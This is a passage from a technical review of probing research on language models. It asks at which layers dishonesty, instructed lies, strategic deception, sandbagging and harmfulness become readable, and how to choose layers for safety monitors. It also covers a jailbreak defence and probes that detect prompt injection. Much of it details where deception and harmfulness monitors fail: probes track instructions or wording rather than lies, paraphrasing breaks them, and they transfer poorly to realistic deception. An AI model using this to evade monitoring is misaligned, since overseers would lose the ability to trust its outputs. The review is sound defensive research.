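| Gemma 2 2B | 2 (1.000) | 0.72–0.75 | 0.994–0.999 | 0.55–0.57 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 (1.000) | 0.82 | 0.993 | 0.55 | 94 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 23 (0.9997) | 0.73 | 0.913 | 0.54–0.56 | 2.6 |

Several controls ruled out simple explanations. Probes trained on shuffled labels and a probe that used only the length of the answer did no better than guessing. Keeping all the answers to each question together in either the training set or the test set lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02.

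#### Does the probe detect dishonesty or fine-tuning?

In a more damaging control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe distinguished these copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards. Any two networks with different weights can produce different vectors as early as the first layer, so a probe can succeed by detecting which network produced them. An onset at layer 1 is therefore not evidence that dishonesty forms there.

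Zolfaghari argues that this fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the average cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.05. But each pair of fine-tuned copies could have its own fingerprint. If training shifted every copy in a random direction, the difference between the two control copies would be almost perpendicular to the difference between the honest and dishonest copies, even if there were no honesty signal. A stronger test would be to train several honest and several dishonest copies, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest.

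The success on MMLU doesn't settle the question either, since a fingerprint would probably carry over to new questions. Rewording the questions reduced the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59, whether by changing a few words, restructuring the sentence, or translating it into another language and back. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the exact wording of the questions, but that doesn't easily explain why the probes did so well on MMLU, where every question was new. The rewording test may also have used copies with different fine-tuning settings, because Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, and a direction that depends on one pair of copies could fail on another.

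Steering gave no reliable evidence that the direction affects answers. Zolfaghari added the direction to the honest copies' activations at several strengths and scored 60 answers at each. In Llama, adding the direction raised the rate of wrong answers from 53% to 80%, but subtracting it also raised the rate, to 78%. Most of the steered Llama answers that Zolfaghari inspected were repeated fragments of text, for which the score means little. In the other models, the changes were small compared with the sampling error and followed no consistent order.

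#### One behaviour, several geometries

Effective rank, which counts the directions that carry the variance, stayed at 60 or above at every layer in both Gemma models but fell almost to 1 in the early layers of Llama and Qwen. The probes separated the two copies perfectly in both cases, so this trained behaviour has no single geometric signature, and the copies can be separated without a sharp fall in effective rank.

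Massive activations could explain the fall in effective rank. Suppose the first token's vector has a length of 1,000 and is the same in every text. It would contribute 50 to an average over 20 tokens, but 25 to an average over 40. Texts with different numbers of tokens would then differ mainly along that one direction, whether their answers were right or wrong. Zolfaghari did not test this, but recomputing the effective rank without the first token would.

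### Instructed lies

Prompts avoid the fingerprint problem because a single network, with the same weights, can receive an instruction to lie and an instruction to be honest. A blog post, the first part of *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, uses this comparison to propose that lying develops in three stages across layers. The experiments asked models whether scientific statements were true or false, keeping only statements that the model judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, the stages were as follows:

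- **Layers 8–9.** The vectors for honest and lying instructions suddenly form separate clusters.
- **Layers 13–14.** True and false statements separate, under both instructions.
- **About layers 13–19.** The direction from true to false under the lying instruction turns relative to the same direction under the honest one. The two start out parallel, pass through a right angle and end up opposite.

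The post suggests that the model first works out the correct answer and then inverts it. The post reports the same stages in 15 models from the Llama, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families, including models with 34 and 70 billion parameters. Qwen 1.8B was an exception. It never lied when instructed to, and its two directions stayed nearly parallel up to the output.

The turn in the last stage doesn't require the model to change its representation of truth. Suppose one coordinate is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, under both instructions. A second coordinate represents the word that the model is about to say, with $+s$ for "true" and $-s$ for "false". An honest model gives a true statement the vector $(1, s)$, while a lying model gives it $(1, -s)$. The cosine similarity between the honest and lying directions is then

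$$\frac{1-s^2}{1+s^2}$$

This is 1 when $s=0$, 0 when $s=1$ and $-0.8$ when $s=3$. The directions turn from parallel to nearly opposite only because the planned answer makes up more and more of the vector. Any model about to output the wrong word should show something similar near the output, so finding opposite directions when a model lies is weak evidence for a special stage of deception.

The different words in the prompts could also explain the separation around layers 8 and 9. The parallel directions at layer 13 are more informative, and are what we would expect if the model represented truth the same way under both instructions. The evidence consists of plots and distances, with no interventions, so it can't show that later layers use this representation to produce the lie.

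#### Is the probe finding the truth or the answer?

Similar depths appear in other models. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes at every layer to predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False". The probes were most accurate around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and around layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, whether the instruction was honest, neutral or deceptive.

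The team also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. In Llama, the features active under honest and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those active under honest and neutral instructions stayed very similar at every layer. This suggests that the instruction to deceive has a distinct effect in these layers, though the different words in the prompts could contribute to the divergence.

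Long and colleagues infer that the middle layers preserve the facts and that later layers change the answer. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, so their probes can't establish this. If a model always obeys an instruction to lie, it answers "False" exactly when the statement is true. A probe that predicts the planned answer therefore also predicts truth when its sign is reversed, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two the layer represents.

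Models don't always obey, either. The table gives the share of simple statements that each model judged correctly.

| Model | Told to be honest | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 92% |

Labelling every answer under the lying instruction as a lie would mislabel nearly all of Mistral's answers and most of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A wrong answer is also not enough to identify a lie. On statements of the form "either A or B", Llama 3.1 8B was right about half the time whichever instruction it was given, so its wrong answers there show no sign of concealed knowledge.

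#### Readable features and features that change the answer

A probe may be able to read truth at a layer where the model doesn't use it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B when the model had been told to deceive. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in the feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, compared with about two expected by chance.

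Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Many of the features the probe uses therefore have little effect on the model's answers.

Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not improve. These features seem to push the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement is true. The study covered only one layer, so it doesn't show whether the two rankings agree better at another depth.

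### Probes for strategic deception

Since labelled examples of strategic deception are scarce, researchers usually train probes on replies given under instructions to be honest or deceptive, then test them on more realistic cases. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) did this in Llama 3.3 70B. In each training pair, the model's reply was the same true fact, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They excluded the last few tokens of the reply, so the probe had to detect the instruction's effect before the sentence was complete. The tests included a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately does badly in a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on such cases.

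In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used the same design in Llama 3.1 8B and compared all 32 layers. They chose layer 12, the earliest with a perfect AUROC on the training pairs. But the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so the choice of layer 12 in particular means little.

The probes also transferred better to one test set than to the other. In the first set, the reply was identical in the honest and deceptive versions and only the background information differed, much as in the training pairs. Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on this set. In the second set, the model played a character with a reason to lie, and the replies differed. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.71. Layer 12 may therefore be a good place to detect a deceptive instruction or context, but not necessarily a lie.

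Steering with the deception direction worked best in layers 11 to 15, where it changed the model's judgement of whether a dialogue was deceptive. Steering hardly changed how deceptive the model's own replies were. For sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim, reading worked best at layer 19 and steering in layers 6 to 10.

#### How much does the layer matter?

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of layer for 2.7%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%.

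These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. For Gemma, they wrote dozens of instruction pairs but tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all roughly halfway through the network or later. If deception becomes readable before layer 20, all three layers might perform alike. The result shows that the choice among these three layers matters little on average, which doesn't conflict with Al Zami and colleagues' finding that the layer was decisive for one kind of lie in Llama 3.3 70B.

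The probe's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of deception. When trained with the standard instructions, the probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.98 on one set of lies but only 0.37 on cases from the MASK benchmark in which the model contradicted a fact it knew. Training with a pair of instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on the MASK cases to 0.70. Natarajan and colleagues chose this pair after seeing the test results, so 0.70 is an upper estimate of what their instruction pairs could achieve.

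Probes trained directly on examples from each test set did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Layer 20 contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in nearly every case, though some of that information may have been quirks of the datasets. The standard probe failed because it had learned an unsuitable direction, so moving it to another layer might not have helped.

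### Do the depths carry over to larger models?

The depths from these studies refer to different events, and only some of them involve a lie.

| Event | Model | Layer / total layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe separates copies trained on right and wrong answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 1/32 | 0.03 |
| Honest and lying instructions separate | Llama 2 7B Chat | 8–9/32 | 0.25–0.28 |
| True and false statements separate | Llama 2 7B Chat | 13–14/32 | 0.41–0.44 |
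| Probe predicts the "True" or "False" answer best | Llama 3.1 8B | 14/32 | 0.44 |
| Probe predicts the "True" or "False" answer best | Gemma 2 9B | 21/42 | 0.50 |
| Researchers' choice for a deception probe | Llama 3.1 8B | 12/32 | 0.38 |
| Researchers' choice for a deception probe | Llama 3.3 70B | 22/80 | 0.28 |

All but the first fall within the dimension peak that Cheng and colleagues found in most of their models, but that peak is too wide for the overlap to be strong evidence of a connection.

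The deception probe's layer is at a smaller relative depth in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter one. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar difference for probes that detect high-stakes situations, such as a dam about to fail. Their best layer was 20 of 32, a relative depth of 0.63, while McKenzie and colleagues had chosen layer 31 of 80, or 0.39, in a 70-billion-parameter model. Larger models may form these representations at a smaller relative depth, but the studies used different rules to select their layers.

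Accuracy carries over between models less well than approximate depth does. On the role-play lies, the 70-billion-parameter probe had an AUROC of 0.96, while the best probe in the 8-billion-parameter model had 0.71. On sandbagging, the standard probe in Gemma 2 9B scored only 0.52. Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes generalised better in larger Llama 2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both separated along the same direction. A probe that fails in a small model might therefore work at a similar relative depth in a larger one, because the larger model represents truth in a way that applies to more kinds of statement.

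## How can a real match be told from chance, and which layer should a monitor read?

Probes for harmfulness, refusal and deception often succeed at depths inside the dimension peak, but the peak covers enough layers that some of these matches could be due to chance. To judge a match, a researcher needs to know how often chance alone would produce one. For someone building a monitor, the more practical question is whether using a depth transition to choose a layer gives a better result than testing every layer.

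### How often would luck produce a match?

Suppose the dimension peak of a 32-layer model runs from layer 7 to layer 20, a span of 14 layers. An onset placed at random would fall inside it 14/32, or 44%, of the time, so a match in one model is very weak evidence. Five independent models would all match by chance only 1.6% of the time ($0.4375^5$), so luck would be a poor explanation if they all did.

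Language models are rarely independent, though, since developers train them on overlapping text and reuse each other's architectures. If the five models came from two families, and models in a family always had the same depths, they would count as only two independent models. All five would then match by chance 19% of the time.

A single transition layer, such as the layer with the largest jump in an order parameter, gives a stricter test. If a researcher counts any onset within two layers of it as a match, five layers qualify and the probability of a chance match is 16%. But this advantage disappears if the researcher can choose among several transitions afterwards. With five unrelated transitions, the probability that at least one lies within two layers of the onset is $1-(27/32)^5$, or 57%.

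These figures assume that an onset is equally likely at every layer. Suppose instead that concepts usually become readable between layers 5 and 20, for reasons unrelated to the peak. Of those 16 layers, 14 lie inside the peak, so the chance of a match rises to 88% for one model and 51% for all five.

A permutation test doesn't require guessing where onsets usually fall. The researcher lists the relative depths of the transition and the onset in each model, computes the average gap, and repeats this with the transitions shuffled among the models. The correct pairing should have one of the smallest average gaps if the transition tracks the onset from model to model. If both depths merely tend to be near the middle, the shuffled pairings will have gaps about as small. Five models allow 120 pairings, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/120, or 0.8%. With three models it is 1/6, which is too high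 to rule out chance.

### When a smooth rise looks like a sudden onset

AUROC can make gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a probe's scores for each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are $d$ apart. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

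where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$.

| Separation $d$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Increase | | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The separation grows by the same amount at each step, but the AUROC rises sharply and then levels off. A plateau in AUROC therefore doesn't mean the representation has stopped changing.

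The apparent onset also depends on the threshold. If the separation starts at zero and grows by 0.25 per layer, the AUROC first exceeds 0.75 at layer 4, 0.90 at layer 8, 0.95 at layer 10 and 0.99 at layer 14. A peak that runs from layer 7 to layer 20 contains all of these layers except layer 4, so a researcher who picked the threshold after seeing the results could turn a miss into a match.

Plotting the separation along the probe's direction, measured on new data, avoids this problem. If a study gives only the AUROC, a reader can invert the formula to estimate the separation, but the estimate becomes unreliable when the AUROC is near 1. For example, Bajwa and Poesio found AUROCs of 0.996 or higher at ten neighbouring layers, which could reflect a separation of about 3.8 or a much larger one.

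### What would a sound test look like?

The researcher should fix the rule for finding the transition before looking at any labels. The rule must specify the measure, the texts, the token position and how to locate the change, for example "the first lasting peak in intrinsic dimension". The researcher should fix and specify the rule for finding the onset in the same way, including its threshold.

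The transition should then appear with several estimators. If it appears with a nearest-neighbour method but not with the participation ratio, or disappears when the first token is excluded, it may be an artifact of the measurement. If two estimators give different layers for the transition, the researcher should report both layers, not just the one closer to the onset.

Each of three controls addresses a different way for a match to mislead.

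| Control | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | The probe reads vocabulary, as it did in nearly untrained copies of Olmo 3 |
| Shuffled labels | The probe has enough freedom to fit anything |
| A prediction from depth alone, such as the average onset in other models | The transition adds nothing to the knowledge that onsets tend to occur at a certain depth |

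Both locations also need error bars. To estimate them, the researcher can repeatedly resample the unlabelled texts and find the transition each time, then repeatedly resample the labelled prompts, retrain the probes and find the onset. Suppose the transition is at layer 12 with a standard error of 2, and the onset is at layer 14 with a standard error of 3. If the errors are independent, the gap is 2 layers with a standard error of 3.6, and its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 9. This is compatible with both a perfect match and an onset nine layers after the transition. To establish a match, the whole interval would have to lie within a tolerance chosen in advance.

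The next step is to test the rule on model families not used to develop it. The prompts should include new kinds of deception as well as paraphrases, since rewording the questions reduced one set of dishonesty probes from nearly perfect performance to almost chance. If paraphrasing moves the onset by six layers but not the transition, the original match depended on the wording.

To test whether a sharp geometric change and a concept's onset (the first layer where probes can detect it) have a common cause, a researcher would suppress the geometric change and train new probes at every layer. Damaging a layer can affect geometry and probes separately, so the experiment also needs a comparison intervention that disturbs the vectors by the same amount but leaves the geometric change intact. If the onset moves under the first intervention but not the second, the two are probably linked.

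### Monitors that use entropy

Two monitoring studies from 2026 compared layers using entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. They found the strongest signal at different depths, but they measured the entropy of different things.

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the model's output matrix to every prompt token at eight evenly spaced layers and computed the entropy of the predicted next token. Average entropy did not consistently indicate whether a prompt was harmful. A better score was the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. For example, if that direction is down and the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, three of the four steps go down and the score is 0.75. The method trains no classifier, but it needs labelled prompts to find the direction,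 which was down in Llama and Qwen and up in Gemma.

The signal was strongest at relative depths of roughly 0.5 to 0.85, and the best depth averaged about 0.69. At the last layer, AUROC was still 0.93 in Qwen but only 0.57 in Gemma. The team then replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests.

| Model | Layer / total layers | AUROC, ordinary harmless prompts | AUROC, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
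|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22/32 | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25/36 | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 19/28 | 0.759 | 0.436 |

With the lookalikes, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in all three models, so harmless prompts tended to score higher than harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. The depth of 0.69 is therefore not evidence about where harmfulness forms. The team also picked this depth by comparing layers on the same datasets. The layers they tested were three to seven apart, which is too far to reveal a sharp transition.

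Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, measured the entropy of attention instead. If an attention head divides its weight over $K$ tokens in shares $p_i$, its normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\ln p_i$$

A head's normalized attention entropy is 1 if it attends equally to all the tokens and 0 if it attends to only one. A head that divides its attention equally between two of eight tokens has a normalized entropy of 1/3.

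In nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, this measure separated harmful requests from maths problems best in the early to middle layers, where the AUROC was close to 1. The best layers differed between models, even as a fraction of each model's depth, although models from the same family tended to be more alike. Dang and colleagues therefore advise using each model's own profile to choose the layer.

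That advice is reasonable, but a profile's usefulness depends on the prompts being compared. School maths problems differ from harmful requests in topic, format and vocabulary, so the layer that best separates the two may not be the best for telling a bomb request from a chemistry question. Attention sinks could also affect the profile, because a head that attends mainly to the first token has low entropy whatever the prompt is about. Dang and colleagues count only a window of recent tokens, which leaves out the first token once the text is longer than the window.

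They also used the signal to trigger a defence. When attention became more spread out (higher in entropy) than it had been at the end of the prompt, the system scaled back what one layer added to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of attacks that failed rose from 38% to 97%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. Raw entropy was a poor trigger even at a well-chosen layer, since the model refused 78% of the harmless requests when the comparison to the prompt's entropy was removed.

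### A defence that failed one layer earlier

Attackers can develop a jailbreak on one open model and use it against another, perhaps because the two models represent harmful prompts in similar ways. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) trained models to represent harmful prompts less like a second model does. They measured the similarity at one target layer and repeated the training with different target layers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, against attacks developed on the defended model itself.

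| Target layer | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 5% | 2% | 0% | 21% | 1% | 3% | 14% | 17% |

Moving the target from layer 15 to layer 16 cut the success rate from 21% to 1%. Wertheizer and colleagues infer that the structure that makes a model comply with attacks lies in a narrow band near the middle of the network.

The table doesn't support such a precise location, because layer 14 worked as well as layer 16. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be chance. The other training settings were those of the final system, which targets the middle layer, so they may have put the other layers at a disadvantage. Only about 2% of attacks from the main test set succeeded against the original Llama 3, so training at layer 15 seems to have made the model more vulnerable. That result may reflect the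 training more than where compliance is represented.

Results differed in other models. In an earlier version of the method, Mistral 7B garbled 53% of its responses to harmless prompts when the target was layer 14, 97% when it was layer 15, and at most 1% when it was layer 16. With the final settings, the garbling almost disappeared at every layer tested. In Qwen 1.5 14B, no more than 3% of attacks succeeded, whichever layer was the target. A boundary that moves or disappears with the training settings is unlikely to be a fixed transition in the original model. Still, anyone who intervenes in a model should test the neighbouring layers, since a shift of one layer can ruin the result.

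### Choosing a layer to read

The exact choice of layer usually matters less when a monitor only reads the representations. The obvious way to choose one is a sweep, in which the designer trains a probe at every layer and keeps the one that does best on held-out labelled examples. A sweep takes little time. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports that scoring every layer took about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples. The designer needs labels to train the probe anyway, so finding a transition without labels saves little work unless it leads to a better layer.

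Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing layers for detecting false answers, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets.

| Layers read | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Five layers with the largest separation between class averages | 0.943 |
| All layers, scores averaged | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
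| Five best layers in cross-validation, scores averaged | 0.954 |

The middle layer, which can be chosen without a search, scored within 0.011 of the best layer. Choosing the layers with the largest separation was hardly better than using the middle one. Averaging the five best layers scored 0.013 higher than the middle layer alone. The team says this gain would cut false alarms by 15% to 20% when the detector catches 90% of false answers.

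Changing the data mattered far more than changing the layer. Lee and colleagues trained a concept direction on pairs of ready-made true and false answers. When they applied it to answers that Qwen2.5 7B had written itself, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. Choosing a different layer from the table would not come close to making up for that loss.

#### Does a transition choose better than a sweep?

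Lee and colleagues did not test a rule based on a transition, but Wang and colleagues did. Their rule, which takes the first lasting dimension peak, matched a labelled sweep on question answering in two instruction-tuned models. It was also about equal in three base models:

| Model and task | First lasting peak | Labelled sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 0.790 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, questions | 0.754 | 0.754 |
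| Llama 3.2 1B, questions | 0.706 | 0.711 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, summaries | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, summaries | 0.771 | 0.712 |

The peak had a clear advantage only on Mistral's summaries. The sweep ranked layers by the classifier's validation loss, and ranking them by AUROC might have narrowed the gap. Finding the peak took about 10 seconds and the sweep about 30, but this hardly matters because the choice is made once per model. This is the most direct evidence that a depth transition can help choose which layer a monitor should read, though it covers only monitors for factual errors.

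A sweep across layers can overstate a monitor's accuracy if the same data is used to choose the best layer and to report its score. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.80 and each measurement has an independent error of about 0.03. The best layer would appear to score about 0.86. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the exaggeration is smaller. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) recommends choosing the layer on a small, separate set of labelled examples and fixing it before the evaluation. Its probes were trained at every layer to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, and the best relative depth varied too much between models to use the same one for all of them.

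For strategic deception, where trustworthy labels are scarce, a layer sweep on instructed lies may only find the layer that best detects the instruction. Choosing the layer from a transition in unlabelled text would avoid that error, but the probe would still learn its direction from the same unsuitable lies. Natarajan and colleagues found that using the single best probe for every kind of deception they tested improved average AUROC by 0.032, while using the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. Both figures rely on choosing probes in hindsight, but they suggest that a designer should first decide which kind of deception to look for.

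#### Combining several layers

A monitor can also read many layers instead of one, for example by joining their vectors into a single long input. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) did this to predict whether a model needs an external tool, which is not a safety concept. In all six models, the combined probe beat probes on the middle and last layers. Its AUROC was 0.024 to 0.059 higher than the middle-layer probe's. The comparison did not include a probe on the best single layer, so part of the gain may come from including a better layer than the middle one.

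Joining layers doesn't always help. Joining all the layers of Llama 3.3 70B produces more than 600,000 coordinates, which makes overfitting easier. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on all the layers did about as well on a safety-monitoring task as a linear probe on the single layer at a relative depth of 0.8, and a small nonlinear network did worse with all the layers than with one. When Lee and colleagues joined an early, a middle and a late layer, they got an AUROC of 0.870, well below the result for the middle layer alone.

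Averaging the scores of separate probes keeps each probe's input small. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses this method with probes at six layers to detect sabotage and deception. The method drops any layer whose average training loss is 0.6 or more; a constant guess would score 0.69. All six layers passed. Because the rule uses only training data, it cannot favour layers that happen to suit the evaluation.

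If the labelled examples resemble the inputs the monitor will read, averaging the few layers that do best in cross-validation is a sensible default. If they don't, a designer could average a band of layers around the middle of the network and also test the layer at the first lasting dimension peak.
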